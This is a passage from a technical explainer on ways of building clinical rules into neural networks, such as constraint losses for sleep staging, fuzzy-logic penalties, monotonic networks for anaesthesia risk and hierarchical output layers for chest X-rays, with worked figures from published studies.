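Sleep-staging networks such as SeqSleepNet and U-Sleep process many epochs together, so they can learn from training data that REM usually follows N2 and seldom follows a long period awake. Among newer networks of this kind, *NeuroLingua* (2025) treats each epoch as a sentence and a run of epochs as a paragraph, and *NeuroSleepNet* (2025) is designed to learn the context from sequences that are as short as possible.

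A long window gives a network the context that a rule refers to, but it is at most a borderline case of a rule-conditioned feature because nothing in it is computed from a rule. Wang and colleagues point out that such a network can still produce rare transitions. Even U-Sleep, which had the fewest violations of the four networks compared earlier, broke the rules more often than the experts did.

An explicit context feature, such as the time since the patient fell asleep, can supply a fact from outside the classifier's input window. But on a new recording no expert has marked when sleep began, so the software has to rely on its own earlier labels. If it marks sleep onset at the wrong time, the feature is wrong for the rest of the night.

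### Why a feature guarantees nothing

Adding a feature doesn't remove any of the network's possible outputs. Training optimizes the network to match the experts' labels, and if the network can do that without the feature, it may ignore the feature. Even if the network uses the feature, other inputs can outweigh it.

Suppose a network receives a flag for "the previous epoch was Wake" and learns to subtract 2 from its internal score for REM when the flag is 1. This multiplies the odds of REM against Wake by e⁻², or about 0.14. In the earlier example, with REM at 0.41 and Wake at 0.39, the odds fall from 1.05 to 0.14 and the software displays Wake instead of REM. But if the odds of REM based on the signal are 20 to 1, they are still 2.7 to 1 after the subtraction, and the software displays REM straight after Wake.

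The flag therefore acts like a soft rule, but its strength of 2 came from the training labels and was not chosen by anyone. That strength might have been close to 0 if the training set had included many patients with narcolepsy, or large enough to hide a real SOREMP if it had included none. In a deep network, the flag's effect also varies with the other inputs, so developers can't describe it with a single number.

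A rule encoder doesn't guarantee compliance either. Seo and colleagues trained DeepCTRL to predict the motion of a double pendulum with friction, under the rule that its energy must never rise, which is a law of physics with no exceptions. They chose α so that more than 90% of predictions obeyed the rule on one set of data, but on the next set only 80.2% did. For a network with a fixed penalty, tuned to the same target, the figure was 71.6%.

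Developers can at least test whether a network uses a rule. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026), a study from outside medicine, describes the decisive check, which keeps the facts of the case fixed, changes only the stated rule so that the correct answer changes, and tests whether the output changes to match. Runs with the rule deleted or shuffled serve as baselines. The researchers had not yet run this check on their own model. The model did well on kinds of synthetic rule that it hadn't seen in training, but they decline to call that rule-following because it may have learned a general pattern of decisions. The same check would suit a sleep classifier, with the flag in place of the stated rule.

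### Do the features improve accuracy?

The evidence is mixed, and the best-controlled experiments are the least encouraging. Dash and colleagues reproduce a comparison over 70 datasets in which flags derived from background knowledge raised the accuracy of a plain neural network. But a network with added knowledge often also has extra inputs or a different structure, and either could explain an improvement.

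MIT CSAIL's *Using Clinical Domain Knowledge for Processing Physiological Data* describes several attempts to build medical knowledge into a recurrent network for intensive care data. Simple changes to the network's structure improved the results, but the improvement did not appear to come from the clinical knowledge. These results are preliminary and come from an undated project page, but they are among the few on physiological signals that separate the effect of structure from that of clinical knowledge.

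*DeePathNet*, a network for cancer data, has known biological pathways built in, which are groups of genes that work together. In a similar test, its developers compared it with a control whose pathways they had randomly altered. The network with the real pathways classified breast cancer subtypes more accurately, but the real pathways made little difference in predicting cancer type or drug response.

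Extra context about the patient can also fail to help. In *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Risk Prioritization*, Carvalho, Morgado and colleagues (2021) sorted 3,427 dermatology referrals by urgency, mainly from photographs. Dermatologists consider the patient's history as well as the picture, but adding information such as age and sex didn't improve the network in most experiments. *Deep Learning for Cardiologist-level Myocardial Infarction Detection in Electrocardiograms* (2019) reports that a network could match cardiologists at detecting heart attacks without hand-made features. With enough examples, a network can often find the useful patterns in the raw signal.

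This suggests that features should help most when examples are scarce, and *DeePathNet* did outperform its control when samples were limited. SLEEPER also reports results on 2,000 recordings from Massachusetts General Hospital, 20 times as many as in ISRUC. The expert flags alone trailed the base classifier by about the same margin on both datasets, 15.5 points on the hospital recordings and 15.3 on ISRUC. But sleep staging may seldom be short of examples, since even a hundred nights contain tens of thousands of labelled epochs. Features are more likely to help a clinic that has recordings from only a dozen patients with a rare disorder, although neither paper tested that case. Readable rules don't guarantee robustness with little data either. Glauer and colleagues got less reliable results when they trained their system on a smaller part of their dataset.

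The other good reason to use these features is that a clinician can review the reasoning. For example, a technician can check "N3, because the epoch resembles those with more than 12 seconds of slow waves" against the trace. For some users, this justifies losing a few points of accuracy, provided they know that the system computed how similar the epochs are and did not measure the waves.

Developers can also examine a trained network's reasoning without changing the network. *Towards Explainable Sleep Stage Classification using Single-Channel Electroencephalogram* (Sandhu, Koenig and colleagues, 2026) compares five methods that score how much each of the 3,000 samples in an epoch contributed to the predicted stage. The researchers checked whether the scores were highest where the EEG activity typical of that stage was strongest, such as slow waves for N3. Integrated gradients matched best,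 in healthy people and in patients with every degree of sleep apnoea. But the five methods gave different results for the same network, so the explanation a clinician sees depends partly on which method the developers chose. The scores also come from a point before the network's last step, which adjusts each label to fit its neighbours, so they don't explain changes made in that step, such as from REM to N1.

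## Rules as penalties in the training loss

A network can ignore a feature because its training loss depends only on the experts' labels. Developers can change that by adding another term, the constraint loss, which grows when the predictions break a rule:

L = L_task + λ × L_constraint

L_task is the ordinary cross-entropy, and λ is the penalty weight. The rule has no effect when λ is 0, but when λ is 0.5, a change in prediction that raises the cross-entropy by 0.1 still reduces the total loss if it lowers the constraint loss by more than 0.2. In *Incorporating Domain Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks*, Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues (2021) give a longer version with separate weights for constraints on the inputs, the outputs and the learned function. They also point out that some constraint losses need no labels, so developers can compute them on recordings that no expert has scored.

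### A penalty for discouraged transitions

Counting the rule violations in the displayed hypnogram doesn't work as a constraint loss for sleep staging. Training adjusts each weight according to the slope of the loss, and the slope of this count is zero nearly everywhere because a tiny change in one weight almost never changes a displayed label.

In StageGuard, Wang and colleagues use the probabilities instead of the labels. If someone drew a label for each epoch at random from the network's probabilities, the chance of getting Wake and then REM would be the probability of Wake in one epoch times the probability of REM in the next. The penalty adds up these products for every discouraged transition and averages them over the recording:

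L_trans = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ_t Σ_(s,s′) P(epoch t−1 is s) × P(epoch t is s′)

Here t runs from 2 to T, and (s, s′) runs over the discouraged transitions. The result is the expected violation rate for labels drawn this way.

For example, if the network gives Wake a probability of 0.55 in one epoch and REM a probability of 0.50 in the next, the pair adds 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.275 to the penalty. Reducing either probability reduces the penalty, so training pushes both down.

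The product treats the two epochs as independent, although they aren't. Suppose a patient was either awake through both epochs or in REM through both, and the signal fits either equally well. The network correctly gives Wake and REM 0.5 each in both epochs. Neither possibility breaks the rule, yet the penalty is 0.25. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the product is an approximation and describe the penalty as a way to steer training, not an exact estimate of the violation rate.

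StageGuard also includes a decoder, which corrects the whole sequence after classification. To separate the effects, Wang and colleagues added the parts one at a time to U-Sleep, using recordings from 16 mice. The penalty alone, with λ at 0.5, had these effects:

| Measure | U-Sleep | U-Sleep with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| Fragmentation index | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy | 91.6% | 91.9% |

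The fall in violations is large, but the gain in accuracy is smaller than its standard deviation across the mice (0.4 points). Each 24-hour mouse recording has 21,600 four-second epochs, so these figures mean about 520 fewer suspect transitions per recording but only about 65 more correct labels. Most of the removed violations must have been replaced by other errors, or by correct labels offset by new errors elsewhere.

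The remaining 1.4% is below Wang and colleagues' doubtful expert rate of 2.1%, but about twice the 0.7% that their mouse labels imply.

### What the penalty does to a real exception

Suppose that a training recording contains a real transition from Wake to REM, and the experts labelled both epochs correctly. Let a be the network's probability for Wake in the first epoch and b its probability for REM in the second. Ignoring the rest of the recording, this pair contributes

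f = −ln a − ln b + λab

The loss f = −ln x + λx depends only on the product x = ab, and its slope in x is λ − 1/x. If λ is 1 or less, the slope is never positive for x between 0 and 1, so the loss is lowest at x = 1 and the network can still fit both labels fully. If λ is above 1, the loss is lowest at x = 1/λ. When λ is 2, the best joint probability is 0.5, which the network could reach by giving each label about 0.71, or by giving Wake 1 and REM 0.5.

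This simplified model assumes that training can choose a and b freely, whereas a real network uses the same weights for every epoch. It also assumes that the signal is clear enough to justify certainty. A small λ is more harmful when the signal is ambiguous.

Suppose the first epoch is clearly Wake, and experts label epochs that look like the second REM in a share r of cases and non-REM in the rest. Without a penalty, the best probability for REM is r. With one, training minimises

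−r ln b − (1 − r) ln(1 − b) + λb

If r is 0.5 and λ is 0.5, the best b is 0.38. The best b exceeds 0.5 only if r exceeds (2 + λ)/4, which is 0.625 when λ is 0.5 and 0.75 when λ is 1. When λ is 2 or more, the best b never exceeds 0.5, however often the experts choose REM.

Even at the λ that Wang and colleagues chose, a penalty can make the classifier mislabel an ambiguous but real event, and they found that some real but rare transitions disappeared. The penalty also worsens calibration, since in the calculation the classifier gives a probability of 0.38 to a label that is right half the time. A decoder that later penalizes the same transition applies the rule twice.

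### From logical rules to losses

Many medical rules take the form "if A, then B". Developers have two main ways of turning such a rule into a loss.

Semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that labels drawn from the network's outputs obey the rule. For the pair above, that probability is 1 − 0.275, so the loss is 0.32. When a violation is unlikely, the loss is close to Wang and colleagues' penalty, but it grows without limit as a violation becomes certain. If −λ ln(1 − ab) replaces λab in the stylised model, this growth prevents the network from fully fitting a real exception at any λ above 0. The best joint probability is 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.67 when λ is 0.5.

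Semantic loss can also require a lot of computation. A rule linking two epochs, each with five possible stages, involves only 25 combinations, but the number grows rapidly as a rule links more outputs.

The alternative is fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) compares several formulas for the truth value of "if A, then B". The loss is 1 minus that truth value. The table applies five of these formulas to the rule "if the previous epoch is Wake, this epoch is not REM". With the same probabilities as before, the premise's truth value a is 0.55 and the conclusion's truth value c is 0.50.

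| Fuzzy logic | Truth of "if A, then B" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + ac | 0.275 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 − a + c, but at most 1 | 0.05 |
| Kleene-Dienes | The larger of 1 − a and c | 0.50 |
| Gödel | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | 0.50 |
| Goguen | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a | 0.09 |

The penalty for the same prediction can therefore be ten times as large under one logic as under another. The Reichenbach loss equals Wang and colleagues' penalty for this pair, because 1 − (1 − a + ac) = a(1 − c), which is the probability of Wake times the probability of REM. Findings about fuzzy rules therefore apply to StageGuard too.

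Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, tested these logics and others on image classifiers. Their rules concerned similarity between classes. For example, if a classifier gave a picture a substantial probability of being a car, it had to rate a truck at least as likely as a dog. On one set of photographs, a modified Reichenbach formula raised the share of outputs that satisfied the rules from 49% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 79.1% to 78.3%. On pictures of clothing, the Łukasiewicz formula raised that share from 84% to 97%, but accuracy fell from 77.6% to 64.6%. Two of the logics slightly lowered the share on the clothing pictures.

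Some of these differences may reflect the choice of λ rather than the logic. Flinkow and colleagues tried values from 0 to 10 and found that the results rose and fell unpredictably, so a few trials couldn't identify the best value. Short training runs didn't reliably identify it either. They say their approach takes too much computation for real applications.

### Obeying a rule by avoiding its condition

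A rule of the form "if A, then B" fails only when A is true and B is false. A network can obey it by predicting B whenever A holds, or by never predicting A. Fuzzy logic allows both. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) defines fuzzy implication so that its truth value never falls when the premise becomes less true.

A network that satisfies a rule by avoiding its condition isn't always wrong. If it outputs Wake and then REM, the first label may be wrong, or the second, or both, or the patient may really have gone straight into REM. Van Krieken and colleagues describe the same four possibilities for a bird that seems to break the rule "all ravens are black". Because most things that aren't black aren't ravens, they argue that the most likely error is calling the bird a raven. They also note that it's impossible to tell from the predictions alone when an exception is real.

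A network trained with the rule "if A, then B" can go wrong by suppressing A in cases where A is true. He, Dai and Li (2022) demonstrated this in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, using objects in four colours and four shapes. Each colour matched exactly one shape, so every blue object was a circle and every circle was blue. They gave the network labels for the shapes but not the colours, and added the rule "if it is blue, it is a circle". After training with the Reichenbach loss, the network no longer called anything blue. With the rule reversed to "if it is a circle, it is blue", it also got shapes wrong, even though it had labels for them.

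The cause was the many objects that were neither blue nor circles. Suppose the network gives a red triangle a probability of 0.02 of being a circle and 0.02 of being blue. The loss for "if it is a circle, it is blue" is only 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02, but its slope with respect to the probability of "circle" is 0.98, close to the maximum. Training on each such object lowers that probability, and their combined effect can outweigh that of the real circles. One remedy He and colleagues propose is to square each loss, which reduces the slope for the triangle to about 0.04 and lets the larger losses dominate training.

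Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, tested the problem on handwritten digits. They removed the label from every 6 in the training data and instead trained the network with the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. They measured how often the network's answers satisfied the rule on images of 6, and how often they did so because the network answered "6". They also tested the trained networks on digits from another collection.

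| Training method | Rule obeyed | Answered "6" | Accuracy | Accuracy on the other collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 27.4% | 0.0% | 89.4% | 75.4% |
| Semantic loss | 97.0% | 0.0% | 85.5% | 48.7% |
| DL2 (another logic loss) | 91.3% | 0.0% | 89.3% | 69.9% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 98.9% | 97.7% | 98.8% | 80.2% |

With semantic loss, the network satisfied the rule on 97% of the 6s but identified none of them correctly. It had learned not to classify the upside-down image as a 9. On the other dataset, it satisfied the rule 98.8% of the time but was right less than half the time. A developer who checked only the violation rate would have considered this a success.

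Li and colleagues' method gives "it is not a 9 upside down" and "it is a 6" separate weights and adjusts them along with the network during training. It also replaces the fixed λ with a value that it updates during training. On this task, the network learned the rule as intended and was about as accurate as one trained with all the labels.

Both experiments withheld labels that would have raised the loss for taking the shortcut. Such shortcuts are less likely in sleep staging, because every epoch in the training data normally has a label, and a network that never predicted Wake would have a very large cross-entropy. A milder version is still possible. The slope of StageGuard's penalty with respect to the probability of Wake is the probability of REM in the next epoch, which is close to 0 for most of the night and close to 1 just before a clear REM epoch. The penalty therefore most strongly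 discourages predicting Wake during brief awakenings that lead straight back into REM, and healthy children have several of those a night.

Logic losses have had mixed results on hospital data. In *Compliance-Aware Predictive Process Monitoring*, De Santis, Park and colleagues (2026) used records of sepsis cases to predict whether a patient would go to intensive care. They added six rules to the training of two kinds of network. With semantic loss, accuracy fell from 81.9% to 79.9% for one network and from 81.5% to 78.6% for the other.

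A Logic Tensor Network, which treats the labels as logical statements and trains on them together with the rules, reached 92.7% and 93.2%. Without the rules, it was no better than the ordinary networks. But De Santis and colleagues built the test set partly from cases that obeyed the rules, to see whether a network could adapt to rules that fewer than 5% of its training cases followed. A network that applied the rules therefore had an advantage on this test that it might not have with the hospital's usual patients.

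### A rule as a starting belief

An earlier experiment shows how training data can overwhelm a rule. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its possible weights instead of one fixed set. The distribution starts as a prior, which expresses beliefs held before seeing the data, and training updates it. Yang, Lorch and colleagues (2019), in *Output-Constrained Bayesian Neural Networks*, multiplied the prior by a factor that favours weights whose predictions obey a rule. On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition, so the factor works like a penalty term:

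ln(posterior) = ln(prior) + ln(rule factor) + Σ ln(probability of each patient's label) + constant

Yang and colleagues applied this to low blood pressure (hypotension) in intensive care. The network received nine measurements, including blood pressure and lactate, and predicted whether clinicians would give fluids or a drug that raises blood pressure. The rule was that clinicians should give one or the other if mean blood pressure was below 65 mmHg. The researchers trained the network twice, once with all the training data and once without any examples below that limit.

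| Training data | Test violations without the rule | Test violations with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Examples below 65 mmHg removed | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| All examples | 0.132 | 0.126 |

(The column headings in the paper have the two settings the other way round, but its text and the missing entries for training violations support this reading.)

Accuracy was about 65 to 66% throughout. The rule cut violations by two-thirds when the network had no examples of very low blood pressure, but hardly at all when it did. This is because the rule contributes only one term to the sum in the equation, while every example adds another. If the records show clinicians leaving some patients below 65 mmHg untreated, enough of those examples will outweigh the rule.

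The clinicians may have departed from the rule for reasons that the nine measurements don't show, such as a patient whose blood pressure is normally low. In that case, the data should override the rule. But if the rule exists to correct poor practice, this method will fail where that practice is common.

In *Incorporating Interpretable Output Constraints in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Yang, Lorch and colleagues later applied rules where data were sparse. Under each of their two rules, a combination of abnormal blood and urine results should lead to treatment. The violation rate fell from 78% to 14%, while test accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.6%. They measured violations on 5,000 points sampled from the region that the rules cover, rather than on real patients, so the lower violation rate applies to combinations of results that the hospital may rarely see.

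### A simulated blood pressure for heart alarms

Developers can also use a penalty to influence what a network learns internally, without stating a rule about its output. *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu, 2026) tests this approach on false alarms. As with the asystole alarms described earlier, blood pressure can show that an apparent arrhythmia is only an electrical fault.

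They used 5,037 alarms from three American hospitals. Experts had judged about 29% of them to be true. The network received the last ten seconds before each alarm, with up to twelve electrical leads, a pulse signal from an optical sensor, and arterial blood pressure if the hospital had recorded it. During training, it had three tasks:

1. Classify the alarm as true or false.
2. Reproduce the pulse signal, using an ordinary small network.
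3. Reproduce the blood pressure, using a simulation of the circulation.

The simulation uses the Windkessel model, which treats the arteries as an elastic reservoir that fills with each heartbeat and drains through the smaller vessels. From its internal representation of the alarm, the network predicts six numbers: the heart rate, the share of each beat during which blood flows out, the strength of the pulse, two resistances and the elasticity of the arteries. These determine the inflow Q, and the simulation then solves

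C × dP/dt = Q − P/R

where P is the pressure in the reservoir, C its elasticity and R the resistance of the smaller vessels. Adding the pressure drop across the other resistance gives a simulated trace. The difference between this trace and the measured one enters the loss with its own λ. The developers remove the simulation after training, so it doesn't run at the bedside.

The main result is a score out of 100 that counts each missed true alarm as five errors. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over five training runs from different random starting points. "Augmentation" means training on copies of the recordings with added noise, missing channels and similar defects.

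| Extra training task | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.84 ± 2.88 | 81.71 ± 2.24 |
| Purely data-driven | 81.41 ± 2.97 | 84.16 ± 0.68 |
| With the Windkessel simulation | 82.26 ± 2.62 | 85.08 ± 1.65 |

With augmentation, the simulation raised the score from 81.71 to 85.08. An ordinary network that reproduced the signals without any physics achieved almost three-quarters of that gain, reaching 84.16, so the table doesn't support Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues' conclusion that the physics is the main reason for the improvement. The remaining 0.92 points are only slightly more than the standard error of the difference, which is about 0.8 if the runs were independent. The two methods differ in sensitivity by half a percentage point, or less than one true alarm in a test set of about 500 alarms.

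Two other details weaken the case that the physics helps. Only about 36% of the recordings include blood pressure, and the error in the simulated pressure fell by just 2 to 3% during training, so the network barely learned to reproduce it. The developers argue that the simulation's fixed structure still sends useful corrections to the rest of the network. They could test this by replacing the Windkessel equations with physically wrong ones of similar complexity, much as DeePathNet replaced real biological pathways with altered ones. If the score stayed at 85 with the wrong equations, correct physics would not be the reason for it.

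The method may be more useful when labels are scarce. With 5% of the labels, the simulation raised the score from 57.1 to 64.7. The gain was 3.9 points with 10% of the labels, about 1 point with 20% or 50%, and 3.4 points with all of them. This uneven pattern suggests that chance accounts for much of each gain.

Training with the simulation also doesn't make the network check the blood pressure when an alarm sounds. In a single test run, replacing the pressure signal with random noise lowered the score by 5 points, while removing the signal lowered it by 1.3 points. A network that had learned to recognise physically impossible pressure should have been able to ignore the noise.

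### Why a penalty guarantees nothing

The software computes a constraint loss only during training. For a new patient, the network applies its fixed weights without checking the output against the rule. Wang and colleagues say that their penalty "cannot guarantee" plausible outputs, so they added a decoder.

Even on the training data, the penalty is only one term in the loss, so training can leave a violation in place if that improves the fit elsewhere. The penalty is also an average, so a mean violation rate of 1% could come from a few violations in every recording, or from many in one unusual patient's recording and almost none in most others.

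A network that rarely breaks a rule on the training patients may still break it often on other patients, because the same weights can produce quite different probabilities from their signals. In the double-pendulum experiment, for example, the network with a fixed penalty broke the rule much more often on the next set of data.

Increasing the penalty weight λ doesn't guarantee that the network will obey the rule for new patients. The penalty still applies only to the training examples, and a very large λ favours any network that avoids violations, however inaccurate. Yang and colleagues suggest sampling many versions of a Bayesian network and discarding those that break the rule. In a small artificial problem, no versions of an ordinary network passed this check, but 96% of those trained with the rule did. However, the software can check each version only at a limited number of points, and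 a new patient may fall between them. To be certain that an output obeys a rule, developers have to either prevent the network from producing violations or check the output itself.

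## Networks that cannot express a violation

Almost every classifier has a last layer that rescales the class probabilities so that they add up to 1. This is a structural guarantee, meaning that the output obeys the rule for every input and every setting of the weights. Unlike a penalty, such a guarantee holds even for a patient who resembles nobody in the training set.

Developers have built such guarantees for rules about the direction of an effect and for rules about which labels can occur together.

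### Fixing the direction of an effect

In a monotonic network, the output never falls when a chosen input rises and all the others stay the same. Developers usually achieve this by controlling the signs of the weights. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes a simple method of storing an unrestricted number for each weight and using its square, which can't be negative.

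Suppose a small network predicts the risk of low blood pressure after anaesthesia. Its inputs are d, the dose of the anaesthetic propofol in mg/kg, and a, the patient's age in decades above 50. The risk must never fall as the dose rises, but it can go either way with age. Here is an invented example:

1. Two hidden units compute h₁ = max(0, d − 0.5a) and h₂ = max(0, 0.5d + a − 1). The weights on d (1 and 0.5) can't be negative, but the weights on a can have any sign.
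2. The output layer computes a score, s = h₁ + 0.5h₂ − 3. The weights on h₁ and h₂ can't be negative either.
3. The network converts the score into a risk, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

For a 70-year-old (a = 2), a dose of 1.5 mg/kg gives a score of −1.625 and a risk of 16%. A dose of 2.5 mg/kg gives −0.375 and 41%. A larger dose can't lower the value of either hidden unit, and no later weight can reverse the effect. If the weight on h₂ had been −3, the extra 1 mg/kg would have changed the score by 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, and the risk would have fallen. The risk can still rise or fall with age. At 1.5 mg/kg, it is 18% at age 50, 16% at 70 and 25% at 90.

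With hidden units of the form max(0, …), the network in this example can't learn that an effect levels off, because each extra milligram raises the score at least as much as the one before. Other types of hidden unit avoid this problem. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes* cites proofs that networks with positive weights can approximate any monotonic function, and *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) extends the result to more types of hidden unit. One of its test datasets, on heart disease, has 13 inputs, but the monotonicity guarantee covers only the two with a fixed direction.

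Developers can also train an ordinary network and then check it. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) describes two methods. One uses exact optimisation to prove that a trained network is monotonic, and the other searches for counterexamples and repairs the network when it finds one. The proof covers every input, but only for the weights checked, so developers have to repeat it after retraining.

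### Low blood pressure after anaesthesia

Sarullo, Samad and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Knowledge Inclusive Monotonic Neural Network Guides Patient-Specific Induction of General Anesthesia*, applied the idea to 201,000 patient records to predict whether mean blood pressure would drop below 65 mmHg in the first ten minutes of anaesthesia. Boosted trees and an ordinary neural network performed best, but nothing in either model required the predicted risk to rise with the dose. They then built a monotonic network in which the risk can't fall as the dose of propofol or fentanyl (an opioid painkiller) rises, because anaesthetists know that larger doses make low blood pressure more likely.

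The monotonic network performed comparably to existing methods, so the constraint seems to have had little effect on accuracy. It did improve the pattern of predictions across doses, which Sarullo and colleagues describe as smoother and more plausible. They fixed the two doses at various values, calculated the risk at each, and drew heatmaps for an average patient and for particular patients. This tests the network's predictions, but finding out whether patients do better when anaesthetists follow the heatmaps would require comparing patients treated with and without them.

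An ordinary network could learn the wrong direction from such records. Anaesthetists tend to give smaller doses to frail patients, whose blood pressure is also more likely to drop, so small doses can look dangerous. The data agreed with the rule for propofol in one group of patients with kidney failure. *Risk factors for post-induction hypotension in patients with end-stage renal disease* reports a median dose of 2.5 mg/kg in those who developed low blood pressure and 2.04 mg/kg in the others. Fentanyl doses didn't differ significantly, but larger doses of both drugs were associated with a steeper fall in pressure over time.

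### Output layers that exclude combinations

Some rules concern labels that depend on each other. In a chest X-ray classifier, for example, the label "pneumonia" implies the label "lung abnormality". If the base classifier gives pneumonia a probability of 0.7 and lung abnormality 0.4, software with a cut-off of 0.5 reports pneumonia but no lung abnormality.

In *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020) add a final layer that raises a parent label's probability to the highest probability among the labels below it whenever the parent's is lower. For example, if the most probable label below "lung abnormality" has a probability of 0.7 and "lung abnormality" has a lower one, the layer raises the parent to 0.7, and the software displays both labels. No cut-off applied to both labels can produce the child without the parent.

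The layer needs its own training loss. Suppose an X-ray shows a lung abnormality that isn't pneumonia, and the network gives pneumonia 0.3 and lung abnormality 0.1. The layer outputs 0.3 for both. Ordinary cross-entropy then pushes the pneumonia score up, because that is the only way to raise the output for lung abnormality. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's loss counts a child's score towards its parent only when the child's label is true, so training lowers the pneumonia score and raises the lung abnormality score. Their network outperformed earlier methods on 20 standard datasets, so a structural guarantee doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

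Another type of layer, which Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) use in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, gives each forbidden combination a probability of zero and rescales the rest. If the two labels in the example are independent, the calculation is:

| Combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia and lung abnormality | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Pneumonia only (forbidden) | 0.42 | 0 |
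| Lung abnormality only | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Neither | 0.18 | 0.31 |

The most probable permitted combination is both labels. But the rescaled probability of pneumonia is only 0.48, so software that applied the 0.5 cut-off to each label separately would display only lung abnormality. A developer could also satisfy the rule by lowering the probability of pneumonia to 0.4, the same as lung abnormality, and the software would then display neither label. The same two numbers can therefore produce any of the three permitted answers, and the rule doesn't determine which is right.

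*MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, 2021) handles rules that involve numbers as well as labels. To keep a parent class's score from falling below its child's, for instance, the output layer computes the parent's score as the child's score plus a quantity that can't be negative. If a rule allows several alternatives, the layer has a branch for each one and learns to choose among them. Hoernle and colleagues tested the method on everyday photographs in 100 classes, which form 20 groups such as trees. The rule required the network to give nearly all of its probability to a single group.

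| Method | Rule obeyed | Correct class | Correct group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 83.8% | 75.0% | 84.0% |
| Penalty (DL2) | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Network that predicts the group first | 100% | 71.2% | 84.7% |
| MultiplexNet | 100% | 74.4% | 85.4% |

With the guarantee, MultiplexNet lost 0.6 points of accuracy on the classes and gained 1.4 on the groups. The purpose-built network, which also always satisfied the rule, lost 3.8 points on the classes. This rule would be a bad one in medicine, because a network that must assign nearly all its probability to one group can't represent real uncertainty between two.

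MultiplexNet also becomes impractical when a rule has many alternatives, and some rules have exponentially many. A night of 960 sleep epochs has far too many permitted label sequences to give each its own branch, so sleep-staging software usually uses a decoder instead.

Unlike these layers, a penalty can leave some violations in place, as a recent clinical system shows. Moon, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Clinically-Grounded Hierarchical Classification for Consistent Chest X-ray Interpretation*, trained a network on 213,361 chest X-ray studies to label 9 body regions, 17 sub-regions and 28 findings. Their penalty multiplies a child label's probability by one minus its parent's, much like Wang and colleagues' penalty for sleep transitions. With a cut-off of 0.5, the labels were consistent in 95.0% of test images, compared with 92.0% without either the penalty or the other added loss term. About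 170 of the 3,403 test images still contained a contradiction. A heavier penalty, used alone, raised consistency to 97.6% but made the network slightly worse at recognising the findings.

Moon and colleagues didn't guarantee their rule, which may be fortunate. They link each finding to every sub-region where it can occur, about seven per finding, and their formula requires all of those sub-regions to be at least as probable as the finding. Correct labels for a patient with pneumonia only in the right lung break this rule, and a layer that enforced it would mark the left lung as abnormal too. The rule should require only that at least one of the possible locations be abnormal.

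Bortolotti and colleagues point out that if a rule wrongly excludes a valid answer, a rescaling layer makes that answer impossible to predict. The layer also helps developers discover exceptions immediately, because any excluded combination in the training data has zero probability and therefore infinite cross-entropy. Developers should find out why an exception occurred before they delete it.

Filtering the data in advance removes this warning. *Graph-Constrained Policy Learning for Extreme Clinical Code Prediction* (2026) describes software that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge notes and can choose only codes its hierarchy permits. Its developers kept only admissions whose codes all appear in the official list of April 2026, so their test can't show what happens when a patient's correct code is missing from the list.

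### Asthma and pneumonia

A direction constraint is most attractive when the training data are misleading. The best-known example comes from a 1990s American project that *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) revisited. The project's researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. But a simpler system, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced a rule that patients with asthma were at lower risk.

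In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. Using this pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that lowered their death rate. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the pattern, and chose logistic regression because they could see the asthma weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

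A monotonic network offers a similar repair. Developers would require that changing "asthma" from no to yes never lowers the predicted risk. Suppose that 5% of patients with asthma died, compared with 11% of otherwise similar patients without it, and that 25% of those with asthma would have died had they stayed at home. An unconstrained network would learn that asthma lowers the risk. The constraint holds the asthma effect at zero, so the network gives both groups a risk of just under 11%, which is still less than half of what patients with asthma would face at home. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) makes the same repair by deleting the asthma effect from a readable model, and calls the edit conservative because asthma may actually raise the risk.

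The same thing happened in a bladder cancer study, *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (Abbas, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), which used boosted trees, not a neural network, to predict whether the cancer would return in 435 patients. The cancer had returned in 45% of patients at the least advanced stage, but in only 28% and 19% of those at the two more advanced stages. When the researchers made one feature worse for each patient and kept the rest fixed, the predicted risk fell in 74% of cases for tumour stage and in 90% for carcinoma in situ, a flat but aggressive form of the disease.

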